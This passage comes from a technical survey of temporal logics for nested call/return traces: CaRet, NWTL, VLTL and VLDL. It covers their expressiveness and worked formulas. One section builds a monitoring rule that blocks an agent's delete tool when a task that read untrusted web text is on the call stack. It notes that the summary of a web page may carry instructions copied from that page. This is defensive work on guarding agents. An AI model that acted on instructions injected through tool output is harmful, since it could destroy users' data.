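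Alur and Madhusudan separate them with the repeatedly bounded traces of calls and returns, those for which there is some number n such that the stack holds at most n symbols infinitely often. This is equivalent to having only finitely many pending calls, since a pending call leaves its symbol on the stack forever and every other symbol is eventually popped. A nondeterministic Büchi VPA can choose a point after which no call will be pending. From there on it marks the first symbol it pushes, so it can tell whenever the stack returns to its height at that point, and it visits a final state each time. If the choice was right, this happens infinitely often.

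Now suppose that a deterministic Muller VPA accepts the same language. We call a group of its states closed if well-matched stretches lead from each state in the group to every other, and none leads out of the group. From any state, some well-matched stretch leads into a closed group. We can therefore build a run that enters a closed group, makes a call, enters a closed group again, makes another call, and so on. There are finitely many groups, so one of them recurs, and some state q in it lies on a loop that leaves at least one call open.

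Consider two traces that both begin by reaching q. The first then repeats a circuit of the group forever, using well-matched stretches that together pass through every state such stretches can visit. The second alternates forever between this circuit and the loop. The automaton must accept the first trace, which has finitely many pending calls, and reject the second, which has infinitely many. But the loop visits no new states, because adding returns to close its calls would make it part of a well-matched stretch from q. Both runs therefore visit the same states infinitely often, so the Muller condition accepts both or neither.

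In *Visibly Pushdown Games* (2004), Löding, Madhusudan and Serre found that the stair-parity condition restores determinism. This condition depends only on a run's steps, the positions after which the stack never falls below its current height. The position just after a call is a step if the call is pending, but not if it later returns. The automaton gives every state a number. Under the ordinary parity condition, it accepts a run if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. The stair-parity condition applies the same test to only the numbers at steps.

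Two states are now enough to recognize the repeatedly bounded traces. The automaton is in state 1 after a call and in state 0 after a return, and each state's name is also its number. If infinitely many calls are pending, infinitely many steps have number 1 and the automaton rejects. Otherwise, every step from some point on has number 0 and the automaton accepts. The automaton visits both states infinitely often on the trace "call, return, call, return, ..." and on the trace that repeats "call, call, return" forever, but only the second trace has infinitely many steps in state 1. The automaton's moves are deterministic, although which positions count as steps depends on the rest of the trace.

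On infinite traces, deterministic VPAs with stair-parity acceptance accept exactly the same languages as nondeterministic VPAs, according to *Formats of Winning Strategies for Six Types of Pushdown Games* (2010). A deterministic VPA can accept some of these languages without a stair condition. *Decision Problems for Deterministic Pushdown Automata on Infinite Words* (2014) shows how to decide whether this holds for the language of a given deterministic VPA with a stair Büchi condition. *History-Determinism vs Fair Simulation* (2024) uses the conversion from nondeterministic VPAs to deterministic stair-parity VPAs to make a game's winning condition deterministic.

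A Büchi VPA can be complemented without constructing an equivalent deterministic Muller VPA. Alur and Madhusudan replace each completed call, from the call to its matching return, with a summary of the state changes it allows and whether each can pass through a final state. An automaton without a stack can read the resulting sequence, and standard methods for infinite traces can complement that automaton. A nondeterministic VPA then computes the summaries as it reads the trace, guessing at each call whether the call will return. For infinite traces, emptiness remains polynomial, and universality and inclusion remain EXPTIME-complete.

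## CaRet: a temporal logic with jumps from call to return

An automaton for local closing needs a stack and a rule for each kind of event. CaRet expresses the same requirement as □(lock → ◇ᵃ unlock), which is the LTL formula for "an unlock follows every lock" with a superscript a added to ◇. The a means that the unlock must occur in the same invocation that took the lock. CaRet keeps all of LTL's operators and adds versions that follow either the events of one invocation or the chain of calls that led to the current event.

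### Three successors

In LTL, "next" always moves from event i to event i + 1, which Alur and colleagues call the global successor of i. They add two more ways to move between events.

The abstract successor of an event is the next event of the same invocation:

- The abstract successor of a call is its matching return. A pending call has none.
- The abstract successor of any other event i is event i + 1, unless event i + 1 is a return. In that case the invocation has nothing left to do, and i has no abstract successor.

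The caller of event i is the latest call before i whose matching return comes after i or does not exist. On trace T this gives:

| Event | Global successor | Abstract successor | Caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call build | 2 | 8 | none |
| 2 lock | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 call test | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| 4 call fetch | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 return fetch | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 unlock | 7 | none | 3 |
| 7 return test | 8 | none | 1 |
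| 8 return build | none | none | none |

Following abstract successors from event 2 gives 2, 3, 7. This is the abstract path of build, which takes the lock, calls test and gets control back. The abstract path of test is 4, 5, 6. Following the callers outwards from event 4 gives 3 and then 1, the calls on the stack when test calls fetch.

Events 6 and 7 have no abstract successor because a return comes next, and event 8 has none because the trace ends. In trace V, event 1 has no abstract successor because "call build" is pending.

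A call belongs to the invocation that makes it, and a return belongs to the invocation that gets control back. So "return test" is on build's path, and its caller is "call build". To reach the events inside test from event 3, a formula must therefore take one global step, to event 4, and then follow the abstract path. The same step from "call fetch" would lead back to test's path, because fetch has no events of its own.

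Not every paper follows these conventions, so the same formula may mean different things in different papers. In *CARET analysis of multithreaded programs* (2017), a return has no abstract successor, and the abstract successor of an internal event is always the next event, even if that is a return. Under these rules, the abstract successor of the unlock at event 6 would be event 7.

### Syntax and meaning

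A CaRet formula has one of these forms:

p | ¬φ | φ ∨ ψ | ○φ | φ U ψ | ○ᵃφ | φ Uᵃ ψ | ○⁻φ | φ U⁻ ψ

Here p is a label that an event can carry, or one of the words call, ret and int for the three kinds of event. In trace T, event 3 is a call labelled test, so it satisfies both "call" and "test", while event 7 satisfies "ret" and "test". The circle means "next" and U means "until". Operators without a superscript use global successors, those with the superscript "a" use abstract successors, and those with a superscript minus sign use callers.

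- ○ᵃφ holds at event i if i has an abstract successor and φ holds there.
- φ Uᵃ ψ holds at i if there are events i₀ = i, i₁, ..., iₖ, each the abstract successor of the one before, such that ψ holds at iₖ and φ holds at all the earlier ones.

The other two pairs of operators work the same way with their own successors. In an until formula, k can be 0, so ψ may already hold at i. As in LTL, ◇ᵃφ abbreviates "true Uᵃ φ", and □ᵃφ means that φ holds at every event on the abstract path. The operators ◇⁻ and □⁻ do the same for the caller path, which here includes its starting event. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first event.

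At event 2 of trace T, ◇unlock is true because unlock holds at event 6. The formula ◇ᵃunlock is false there because the abstract path 2, 3, 7 does not contain event 6.

A formula can combine all three paths. Winkler, Gehnen and Katoen (2021), in *Model Checking Temporal Properties of Recursive Probabilistic Programs*, give an example from a simulated epidemic. Each infected person is an invocation of infectYoung or infectElder, which calls one of these procedures for every further person it infects. When infectElder returns, it reports whether the patient died. The authors ask how likely it is that a young person, infected through a chain of only young people, infects an elderly person who then dies. In slightly shortened form, their formula is

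◇(□⁻young ∧ ◇ᵃdied).

The outer ◇ requires a suitable event somewhere in the run. □⁻young requires everyone in the chain of infection to be young, including the current person. ◇ᵃdied requires the current invocation itself to receive a report of a death. A plain ◇ would also count deaths further down the chain or in a different branch.

The abstract operators obey nearly the same laws as LTL's. Pucella gives axioms for CaRet without the caller operators, and most of them are LTL axioms with a superscript added. For calls, however, he needs a separate axiom for every possible number of calls inside the invocation, because the logic cannot directly state that a stretch contains as many calls as returns.

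### Pre-conditions, post-conditions and returns

Suppose each event of T also carries the label "free" if nobody holds the lock just after it. Events 1, 6, 7 and 8 carry it, and events 2 to 5 do not. Consider the requirement that whenever test starts with the lock held, it returns with the lock free:

□((call ∧ test ∧ ¬free) → ○ᵃ free)

The box applies the requirement at every event. The part before the arrow picks out the calls of test that satisfy the pre-condition, and ○ᵃ jumps from each one to its matching return, where the post-condition must hold. In T the only such call is event 3. Its matching return is event 7, which carries "free", so the formula is true.

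This is total correctness, because ○ᵃ free is false if the call never returns. For partial correctness, we replace ○ᵃ free with ¬○ᵃ¬free. The formula ○ᵃ¬free means "there is a matching return, and the lock is not free there", so its negation holds if the return is missing or the lock is free there. The first four events of T satisfy partial correctness but not total correctness.

Neither formula checks that the names of the call and return match. In trace V, the abstract successor of "call test" is "return build", so a post-condition for test would apply when build returns. If the post-condition held there, the formula would be true even though test never finished. Writing ○ᵃ(test ∧ free) avoids this.

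"Every call returns" is written □(call → ○ᵃ ret). The "ret" only makes the formula easier to read, since the abstract successor of a call is always a return. T satisfies the formula, and V violates it at event 1.

A weaker version, ◇□(call → ○ᵃ ret), requires this only from some point on. On infinite traces it defines the repeatedly bounded traces, which ordinary deterministic Muller VPAs cannot recognise. The formula does not limit the height of the stack, because calls that return can still nest to any depth. Alur and colleagues show that a recursive state machine satisfies it exactly when there is a number n such that no run has more than n calls that never return. They also note that CaRet cannot express that the stack stays below some unspecified height.

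The formula ○⁻○ᵃφ requires φ to hold when the current invocation returns. The operator ○⁻ moves to the call that started the invocation, and ○ᵃ jumps from that call to its matching return. In T, these steps lead from event 2 to event 1 and then to event 8, and from event 6 to event 3 and then to event 7. The formula is false at event 8 because that event has no caller.

This pattern gives a useful way to check locks:

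□(lock → ○⁻○ᵃ free)

T satisfies the formula, since the lock is free when build returns. If every invocation returns and the lock is not reentrant, the formula is equivalent to closing in scope. The formula depends on the label "free", which the logging software must supply. It is conjectured that CaRet cannot express closing in scope using only the lock and unlock events.

### Local and matched closing

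Alur and colleagues write the local version of "every request p gets a response q" as □((t ∧ p) → ◇ᵃq), where the label t marks events that happen within the module of interest. Local closing has the same form, without t if it should apply everywhere:

□(lock → ◇ᵃ unlock)

The formula is false on T because build's path 2, 3, 7 has no unlock. It is true on "call build, lock, unlock, return build" but false on "call build, lock, return build, unlock", where the search for an unlock ends at event 2 because that event has no abstract successor. V satisfies the formula trivially because it has no lock.

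Care is needed when a requirement starts from the event after the present one. For example, an invocation that writes to a variable may have to read it before writing again. We can express this as

□(write → ○ᵃ(¬write Uᵃ read)).

The formula would accept "call build, write, return build, read" if it used a plain ○ instead of ○ᵃ. The global step after the write leads to the return, which belongs to build's caller, so the caller's read would count as build's.

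Matched closing needs one formula for each task name x:

□((call ∧ x) → ○ᵃ x)

The whole requirement is the conjunction of these formulas. On T the jumps lead from 1 to 8, from 3 to 7 and from 4 to 5, and the names agree each time. V violates the formula twice, because "call build" has no matching return and the return that matches "call test" is named build.

If calls may stay open, we use □((call ∧ x) → ¬○ᵃ¬x) instead, which forbids only a matching return with the wrong name. V still fails at event 2, but the first four events of T now pass. The two versions correspond to the two automata for matched closing, except that only the automata reject a return that has no call. To exclude such returns, we add ¬ret ∧ ¬◇ᵃ(¬call ∧ ○ret), evaluated at the first event. The abstract path from the first event visits only the outermost level of the trace, and a return that directly follows an internal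 event or another return at that level has no call to match.

The conjunction grows with the number of names, and CaRet has only finitely many labels. If a program has already compared each return with the latest open call and labeled it "same task" or "different task", the check becomes □(ret → same), which is plain LTL because the program has done the matching.

### Requirements on the call stack

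A module A may run only within B, with no call to C in between. Alur and colleagues express this as

□((call ∧ A) → (¬C U⁻ B)).

At each call of A, the until operator moves outwards through the callers and must reach a call of B without first passing through a call of C. If A is fetch, B is build and C is test, the search from event 4 of T passes through event 3, a call of test, so the formula is false. The weaker requirement that fetch runs somewhere within build, □((call ∧ fetch) → ◇⁻build), is true.

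The formula □((call ∧ critical) → □⁻privileged) requires every procedure on the stack to have a certain privilege when a critical procedure starts. More generally, CaRet can express any star-free property of the stack, meaning any property LTL could express if the stack were a finite trace. Rules about the stack can also depend on earlier events. For example, □(network → □((call ∧ delete) → ◇⁻approved)) requires an approved caller for deletions only once something has used the network.

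Because the caller path includes the event where it starts, a formula about other calls on the stack must first step outwards. Alur and colleagues do this when they describe runs in which no interrupt handler interrupts another of the same kind:

□((call ∧ handler) → ¬○⁻◇⁻handler)

Without ○⁻, every handler would count as interrupting itself. We can also use ○⁻ to count the handlers on the stack. Let h₁ be ◇⁻handler, and let hₙ₊₁ be ◇⁻(handler ∧ ○⁻hₙ) for each n ≥ 1. At a call, hₙ means that the stack, including this call, holds at least n handlers. We can then write the limit of ten handlers as □(call → ¬h₁₁).

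### A delete tool and untrusted input

Suppose that an agent may use its delete tool only if an approved task is among the callers, and no task that has read untrusted input stands between them. In the following trace, the user has approved the cleanup task, and the web tool brings in text from outside:

```
1   call cleanup        approved
2     call summarise
3       call web
4       return web      untrusted
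5       call delete
6       return delete
7     return summarise
8     call delete
9     return delete
10  return cleanup
```

The deletion at event 5 should be forbidden because summarise has just read a web page, but the deletion at event 8 comes directly from the approved task.

The pattern for modules A, B and C suggests a first attempt. The harness labels a call "tainted" if it starts a task with untrusted input, and the rule is

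□((call ∧ delete) → ○⁻(¬tainted U⁻ approved)).

This allows event 5, whose callers are events 2 and 1. Event 2 is not tainted, because the task had read nothing when it started, and event 1 is approved. The untrusted text arrived at event 4, which is not on the caller path.

We need to look back over what each task has done so far. Alur and colleagues mention that an abstract predecessor, which reverses the abstract successor, can join the logic without making model checking harder. Let ◆ᵃφ mean that φ holds now or at an earlier event on the same abstract path, and let "clean" abbreviate ¬◆ᵃuntrusted. The rule becomes

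□((call ∧ delete) → (clean U⁻ ○⁻approved)).

At event 5, the caller is summarise, which has no approval, so "clean" must hold before the search can move outwards. "Clean" fails because the abstract path leads back from event 5 to event 4, where the untrusted text arrived, so the rule forbids the deletion. At event 8, the caller is the approved task, so the rule is satisfied immediately. If summarise had started a helper to do the deleting, the helper would be clean, but the search would move out to the call that started the helper, find the untrusted text earlier on that path, and fail.

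The label "untrusted" is attached to the return of the web tool. In CaRet, that return belongs to summarise, the task that receives the text. The part of the formula to the right of the arrow refers only to the past, so a harness can decide whether to allow a deletion before it runs.

The rule does not check what the approved task itself has read. If that matters, we replace ○⁻approved with (clean ∧ ○⁻approved). The verdict on event 8 then depends on event 7, where summarise returns its summary of the web page. If the harness labels this return "untrusted" too, the rule forbids the deletion. Otherwise, it allows the deletion, even though the summary may contain instructions copied from the page. Summarise is no longer on the stack at event 8, so the rule can detect this risk only from a label on its return.

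### Traces that stop while calls are open

The original definition of CaRet covers infinite traces, where a call without a matching return never returns. Aiba, Waga and colleagues (2025) apply the same definitions to finite traces in *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications*. As in LTL, "next" is false at the last event. But a call with no return in a finite trace may be unfinished or abandoned, and CaRet formulas do not distinguish the two cases. Winkler and colleagues point out that whether an open call has an abstract successor depends on how the trace continues.

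Verdicts can therefore change as a trace grows:

| Requirement | T after event 4 | T after event 8 |
|---|---|---|
| total correctness of test | false | true |
| partial correctness of test | true | true |
| every call returns | false | true |
| matched closing, every call must return | false | true |
| matched closing, calls may stay open | true | true |
| local closing | false | false |
| fetch runs only within build | true | true |

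A verdict of "true" can also be provisional. If event 5 had been "return test", the version of matched closing that allows open calls would have become false, and no later event could have made it true again. The formula for repeatedly bounded traces loses its meaning on a finite trace, where ◇□φ holds exactly when φ holds at the last event. The formula then requires only that the trace does not end with a call.

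LTL has the same difficulty. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) discusses two principles that Bauer and colleagues proposed for checking running systems. Impartiality means giving no definite verdict while some continuation could still change it, and anticipation means giving one as soon as no continuation can. LTL on finite traces violates both. It treats "always p" as true while p has held so far, although p may fail at the next event. It treats "there is a later event" as false at the last event, although any continuation makes it true.

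A common way to avoid finite traces is to repeat the last state forever, but Pucella warns that this is not always reasonable. Repeating "return build" would add endless returns without calls, and repeating "call fetch" would make the stack grow forever. Adding internal events instead keeps the matching intact, but it turns every open call into one that never returns, so an unfinished call looks the same as an abandoned one.

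The trace itself has to supply the difference. A harness can write an internal event "end" when the run is over. We then combine the version of matched closing that tolerates open calls with

◇end → □(call → ○ᵃ ret).

The first four events of T satisfy both parts. If the fifth event is "end", the second part fails because build, test and fetch are still open. This treats every call left open at the end as abandoned, whether it crashed, someone cancelled it, or the harness lost its result.

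Stack inspection works on unfinished traces only if open calls count as callers, as they do in the 2004 definition. In their 2008 paper, Alur and colleagues count only calls that have a matching return in the trace. Under that definition, after four events of T, event 4 would have no caller, although test and build are both running. The delete rule would also reject every deletion when the agent requests it, because the approved task has not returned yet.

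## Requirements on everything that happens inside a call

Closing in scope allows the unlock to happen inside anything build calls, as long as it comes before build returns. None of CaRet's three paths covers exactly the events this requirement concerns. The abstract path of build skips everything inside test, the global path continues after build has returned, and the caller path goes only outwards, to calls that are already open.

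A CaRet formula can search the called tasks if it knows how deep to look. Let

φ₀ = ◇ᵃunlock and φₙ₊₁ = ◇ᵃ(unlock ∨ (call ∧ ○(¬ret ∧ φₙ))).

The formula φ₀ searches only the current invocation. The formula φ₁ also searches the calls this invocation makes. In φ₁, ○ steps to the first event inside a call, and ¬ret excludes calls that have no events of their own. At event 2 of trace T, φ₀ is false and φ₁ is true, because the search enters test at event 4 and finds the unlock at event 6. If test called a cleanup procedure to do the unlocking, we would need φ₂. Each formula stops at a fixed depth, so none is enough for a recursive program.

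We could instead search the rest of the trace for an unlock and check that build is among its callers, with □(lock → ◇(unlock ∧ ◇⁻build)). This accepts "call build, lock, return build, call build, unlock, return build", where the first build returns with the lock held and the second releases it. The formula requires some build to be running at the unlock, but not the one that took the lock.

Alur and colleagues conjecture that no CaRet formula expresses requirements of this kind, but they add that a proof appears to be difficult. First-order logic over nested words is known to express everything CaRet can. They also believe that it can express more, which would mean that CaRet is not first-order complete. Closing in scope is a first-order property: every lock x has a later unlock y, and every return between x and y ends a call made after x. A proof that CaRet cannot express it would therefore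 prove both conjectures. Proving that CaRet is not first-order complete would not be enough to prove the first conjecture, since CaRet might express closing in scope and miss some other first-order property. Bozzelli and Sánchez, in *Visibly Linear Temporal Logic*, call first-order completeness an open question for CaRet. Chiari, Mandrioli and Pradella (2021), in *A First-Order Complete Temporal Logic for Structured Context-Free Languages*, still list CaRet's incompleteness as a conjecture.

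### Summary paths

A summary path is the shortest route from an event i to a later event j when each move may go either to the next event or from a call to its matching return. It follows one rule. At a call whose matching return comes at j or earlier, jump to that return. At any other event, go to the next one. In trace T this gives:

| From | To | Summary path |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 2, 3, 7 |
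| 2 | 8 | 2, 3, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 |

The abstract path from event 2 always skips the inside of the call to `test`. A summary path skips it only if the path's destination lies beyond the call, so the summary path to event 6 goes inside.

The formula φ U^σ ψ holds at event i if ψ holds at some event j, at i or later, and φ holds at all earlier events on the summary path from i to j. Every later event has a summary path leading to it, so "true U^σ ψ" means the same as ◇ψ and does not stop when the invocation returns. Alur and colleagues therefore also define summary-down paths, which may enter calls or skip them but may reach a return only by jumping from its call. A summary-down path that starts inside an invocation can never leave it. The corresponding until operator is U^σ↓, and closing in scope becomes

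□(lock → true U^σ↓ unlock).

The path 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in trace T is a summary-down path. It enters test between events 3 and 4, and it reaches its only return, event 5, by jumping from "call fetch". So the formula is true on T. It is false on "call build, lock, return build, unlock", because a path to the unlock would have to step from the lock onto "return build", which a summary-down path can't do. The depth at which the unlock happens makes no difference.

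The operator has a blind spot, which is harmless here only because the left side of the until is "true". Suppose that a value written during a call must be read before anything overwrites it, and consider this trace:

```
1  call build
2    write
3    call test
4      write
5    return test
6    read
7  return build
```

The summary path from event 2 to the read is 2, 3, 5, 6, which skips the second write. The formula □(write → ○(¬write U^σ↓ read)) therefore accepts the trace, even though test overwrites build's value before anyone reads it. We can repair the formula by adding a condition on every skipped call, but this makes the formula hard to read.

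### The within operator

The formula W φ holds at a call if φ holds there once we delete everything before the call and everything after its matching return. If the call is pending, the remaining stretch runs to the end of the trace. Alur, Etessami and Madhusudan proposed this within operator in 2004, along with CaRet. Inside the stretch, an ordinary ◇ cannot look past the return, because nothing is left there. Closing in scope can then use the plain LTL formula for "an unlock follows every lock":

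□(call → W □(lock → ◇unlock))

Trace T has three calls to check. The stretch for build is the whole trace, where the unlock follows the lock, and the stretches for test and fetch contain no lock. When a lock lies inside several nested calls, the formula applies to it once for each call, so the unlock must come before the innermost call returns.

The requirement about overwriting is □(call → W □(write → ○(¬write U read))). This formula is false on the trace above because the plain until passes through event 4.

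The two versions of closing in scope disagree about locks taken outside any call:

| Trace | □(lock → ◇unlock) | □(lock → ◇ᵃunlock) | with U^σ↓ | with W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | true | false | true | true |
| call build, lock, return build, unlock | true | false | false | false |
| lock, call test, unlock, return test | true | false | true | true |
| lock, call test, return test | false | false | false | true |

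In the last trace nobody releases the lock, but no call contains the lock, so the formula with W doesn't apply to it. The formula with U^σ↓ treats the top level of the trace as another call. A harness can remove this difference by recording the agent's whole run as a call. The two formulas would also give different results if a return could carry the label "unlock", because the stretch that W covers includes the return, while a summary-down path from inside the call stops before it.

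Care is also needed when a summary-down path starts at the call itself. The formula □((call ∧ test) → W □¬lock) requires that neither test nor anything it calls takes the lock. For a requirement of this form, Alur and colleagues offer an alternative without W, which here would read □((call ∧ test) → ¬(true U^σ↓ lock)). By their definition, however, a summary-down path may jump from "call test" to its return and carry on in the caller. The alternative is therefore false on "call build, call test, return test, lock, unlock, return build", where test never touches the lock. Stepping into the call first solves the problem:

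□((call ∧ test) → ¬○(¬ret ∧ true U^σ↓ lock)).

### NWTL and first-order logic

Nested word temporal logic (NWTL) interprets "until" and its past-time counterpart, "since", along summary paths. It also has operators for the next and previous event, and for the jump from a call to its matching return and back. Its formulas can also use labels, "and", "or" and "not".

The operator U^σ↓ is not in this list, but we can express it. The following NWTL formula states closing in scope:

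□(lock → ((○ret → call) U^σ unlock))

The condition ○ret → call must hold at every event on the path before the unlock. That is, if a return comes next, the current event must be a call. The path can therefore reach a return only from the matching call, so it is a summary-down path.

Alur and colleagues prove that NWTL is first-order complete on both finite and infinite traces. NWTL formulas express exactly the same properties as first-order formulas with one free variable, which stands for the event where the formula is evaluated. These first-order formulas may use the order of events, their labels and the matching relation μ.

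Translating NWTL into first-order logic mainly requires describing summary paths. An event z between x and y is off the summary path from x to y exactly when the innermost completed call around z starts at x or later and returns at y or earlier. First-order logic can express this condition directly.

The opposite translation goes through trees. We turn a trace into a tree with its first event at the root. A completed call gets two children, namely the next event and the event after its matching return. (If the trace ends with that return, only the next event remains.) A matching return gets no children, and every other event has the next event as its only child. Trace T becomes:

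```
1 call build
└─ 2 lock
   └─ 3 call test
      ├─ next event:       4 call fetch
      │                    ├─ next event:       5 return fetch
      │                    └─ after the return: 6 unlock
      │                                         └─ 7 return test
      └─ after the return: 8 return build
```

For a finite trace, the proof then takes three steps:

1. It rewrites the first-order formula about the trace as a first-order formula about the tree.
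2. It applies an earlier result about finite trees: a temporal logic with until and since along branches, and single steps between parents, children and siblings, can express every first-order property of a node.
3. It translates this tree logic into NWTL. The branches of the tree are almost summary paths. From event 2 to event 8, the tree gives 2, 3, 8 and the summary path is 2, 3, 7, 8, because the tree also jumps over the return. NWTL can correct for these differences.

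An infinite trace produces a tree with a single infinite branch, which contains the events outside all completed calls. A finite tree hangs from each completed call on this branch. First-order formulas of a given quantifier depth can distinguish only finitely many kinds of finite tree. Labeling each event on the branch with the kind of tree that hangs there therefore gives an ordinary infinite sequence with finitely many labels. The proof is completed by applying Kamp's theorem, by which LTL with past operators has the same expressive power as first-order logic on ordinary sequences.

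Because NWTL is first-order complete, adding CaRet's until operators to it makes formulas more convenient but adds no expressive power. It also follows that three variables, reused as needed, are enough for any first-order formula about a single event of a nested word. The conference version of the paper also claimed that formulas evaluated at the first event never need "since", but the claim was withdrawn when a lemma about trees from earlier work turned out to be false. First-order completeness does not depend on that lemma.

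CaRet itself needs only a few additions to become first-order complete. One sufficient set is the operator for the previous event and two relatives of within, R and C. R φ evaluates φ on the stretch from the current event to the return of the current invocation, or to the end of the trace if there is none. C φ evaluates φ on the stretch from the current invocation's call, or from the start of the trace if there is none, up to the current event. With R, closing in scope can be written □(lock → R ◇unlock), perhaps the most readable version. The original within operator also suffices, provided the logic has until and since for all three of CaRet's paths and can step backwards. This confirmed a conjecture from 2004.

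### How much shorter within can make a formula

Adding within to NWTL can make formulas exponentially shorter, but it doesn't let us state anything new, because a first-order formula can already restrict its variables to the events between a call and its return.

Suppose that each event may carry any of the labels a₀, a₁, ..., aₙ. We require that during every completed call, each event that agrees with the call on a₁ to aₙ also agrees with it on a₀. A formula that uses the within operator W can express this in length proportional to n. W deletes everything before the call, so the call becomes the only event without a predecessor. At any later event, the formula can use this property to refer to the call and compare the labels one by one. Without W, several calls may enclose the event, and the formula would have to refer to the same call for each of the n + 1 labels.

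Alur and colleagues prove that every equivalent formula without the within operator must be exponentially longer by counting the states and stack symbols an automaton would need. Take 2ⁿ calls, each nested in the one before, with one call for each combination of a₁ to aₙ. Each call may or may not also carry a₀, which gives 2^(2ⁿ) possible beginnings. The calls are followed by 2ⁿ internal events with the same combinations, which must repeat the same pattern of a₀ exactly because they lie inside all the calls. An automaton cannot read its stack at internal events, so it needs doubly exponentially many states and stack symbols to distinguish the beginnings. An NWTL formula of length m translates into an automaton of size 2^O(m), so a formula for this requirement must have length exponential in n.

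The short formulas are harder to check, since within raises the worst-case time for model checking from exponential to doubly exponential.

### Counting and the visibly pushdown languages

First-order logic cannot count modulo a number, so it cannot express "an even number of calls are open", although a VPA can. NWTL therefore expresses only some of the visibly pushdown languages (VPLs).

Chiari and colleagues doubt that the gap matters much in practice. They work with a class of languages larger than the VPLs, in which one event can end several calls, as an exception does. They report that the first-order properties in this class are exactly the noncounting ones, and they know of no programming language or data format that relies on counting. They note, for example, that no language requires programs to have an even number of nested loops. But this argument is about the syntax of languages,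 and a requirement on a program's behaviour can involve counting even when the language does not. Bozzelli and Sánchez give the example of requiring the stack depth to be a multiple of some number N whenever a procedure A starts.

If no return is pending, a machine with two states and no stack can check this for N = 2 by switching states at every call and every return. Other requirements need both counting and a stack. For example, to check that each invocation of build calls test an even number of times, an automaton must keep a separate count for every build that has not yet returned. It can store the outer counts on its stack while an inner task runs.

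Monadic second-order logic with μ can express all of these, but checking its formulas can take an extreme amount of computation. Another logic that can express all VPLs uses fixed points, which Bozzelli and Sánchez consider hard to use for writing specifications. Two later logics keep the style of LTL and put a description of a whole stretch of the trace inside each temporal operator. Both are defined for infinite traces, so the examples below extend trace T with internal events that continue forever.

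### VLTL: expressions for nested stretches

Visibly linear temporal logic (VLTL), the logic of Bozzelli and Sánchez, describes stretches with visibly rational expressions. These are regular expressions with two additional operators. Substitution replaces a placeholder event, written ▫ here, with a complete call, meaning a stretch from a call to its matching return. Closure repeats such substitutions any number of times. Suppose we start with the two patterns

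call build, ▫, return build  
call test, ▫, return test

and finally replace the placeholder with "call fetch, return fetch". The closure then generates every nesting of builds and tests around a fetch, always with the correct names on the returns. One of the results is trace T without its lock and unlock.

The formula "α; φ" holds at an event if some stretch that starts there matches the expression α and φ holds at the last event of that stretch. Let wm stand for any well-matched stretch and int for any internal event. Closing in scope is then

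□(lock → (int · (wm · call)* · wm · int); unlock),

where the dot means "followed by" and the star means "repeated any number of times, possibly zero". Between the lock and the unlock, the expression allows completed calls and calls that are still open, but no return from an invocation that was open when the lock was taken. For the requirement on stack depth, a similar expression looks back from the call of A to the start of the trace and repeats a block with exactly N open calls.

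VLTL also has a generalised until, called the power operator, which moves through the trace one stretch at a time, where each stretch matches a given expression. If the expression matches either a complete call or two neighbouring events of the same invocation, the operator becomes CaRet's Uᵃ. In this way, every CaRet or NWTL formula translates into a VLTL formula of proportional length. VLTL expresses exactly the VPLs of infinite traces.

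### VLDL: automata inside the operators

Weinert and Zimmermann (2018), in *Visibly Linear Dynamic Logic*, put VPAs in the place of expressions. Their logic, VLDL, has two temporal operators:

- ⟨𝒜⟩φ holds at an event if the automaton 𝒜 accepts some stretch that starts there and φ holds at the event right after the stretch.
- [𝒜]φ holds if φ is true after every stretch that starts there and that 𝒜 accepts.

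The stretch may be empty, and 𝒜 always starts with an empty stack. All automata in a formula must use the same declaration of calls and returns.

Even nesting depth needs one small automaton, 𝒜odd, with the states "even" and "odd". It starts in "even" and accepts in "odd". Every call pushes a blank symbol and switches the state, and every return that pops a blank switches it back. Internal events and pending returns change nothing. The requirement that an even number of calls are open whenever fetch starts is

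[𝒜odd]¬(call ∧ fetch).

Evaluated at the first event of T, the formula concerns the following states, each reached just before the event in question:

| Event | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open calls before it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| State of 𝒜odd | even | odd | odd | even | odd | even | even | odd |

The automaton accepts the stretches that end just before events 2, 3, 5 and 8. None of these events is a call of fetch, so T satisfies the formula. The same requirement for test would fail at event 3.

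Closing in scope takes an automaton with a single state. It pushes a blank at each call and pops one at each return, and it has no transition for a return when the stack is empty. If we call it 𝒜scope, and 𝒜all accepts every stretch, the formula is

[𝒜all](lock → ⟨𝒜scope⟩unlock).

In trace T, 𝒜scope accepts events 2 to 5, and the unlock follows. In "call build, lock, return build, unlock", 𝒜scope gets stuck at the return. Weinert and Zimmermann use the same pattern for a program that moves through directories. Entering a subdirectory is a call, going back to the parent directory is a return, and a program that obtains superuser rights must give them up before leaving the directory where it obtained them.

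A plain VPA could check each of these requirements, so the argument for VLDL is that it makes specifications easier to write and change. For example, one requirement is that if p holds when a module starts, it holds again when the module returns. The VLDL formula follows this sentence closely, and its two automata only count open calls. An equivalent single automaton must also record on its stack whether p held at each call, and no part of its diagram corresponds to "if" and "then". An engineer can also combine two requirements by joining their VLDL formulas with "and" instead of building another automaton. This advantage is plausible, but the paper supports it only with worked examples and reports no trial with people who write specifications.

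VLDL also expresses exactly the VPLs of infinite traces. The translation from automata to formulas starts from a deterministic stair-parity automaton. A formula can identify the steps of a trace, because a position is a step if no stretch starting there ends in an unmatched return. It can then require that some state with an even number occurs at infinitely many steps and that, from some point on, no step has a state with a higher number. The translation from formulas to automata first builds an automaton that can jump from a call to its matching return and run several copies of itself at once, and then turns that into a VPA. Both translations can produce a result exponentially larger than the input. This growth is unavoidable in the worst case when translating formulas to automata, but it is not known whether it can be avoided when translating automata to formulas.

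The restriction to visible pushes and pops is essential because no algorithm could decide whether a formula is satisfiable if the operators contained arbitrary deterministic pushdown automata.

### Logics for several possible futures

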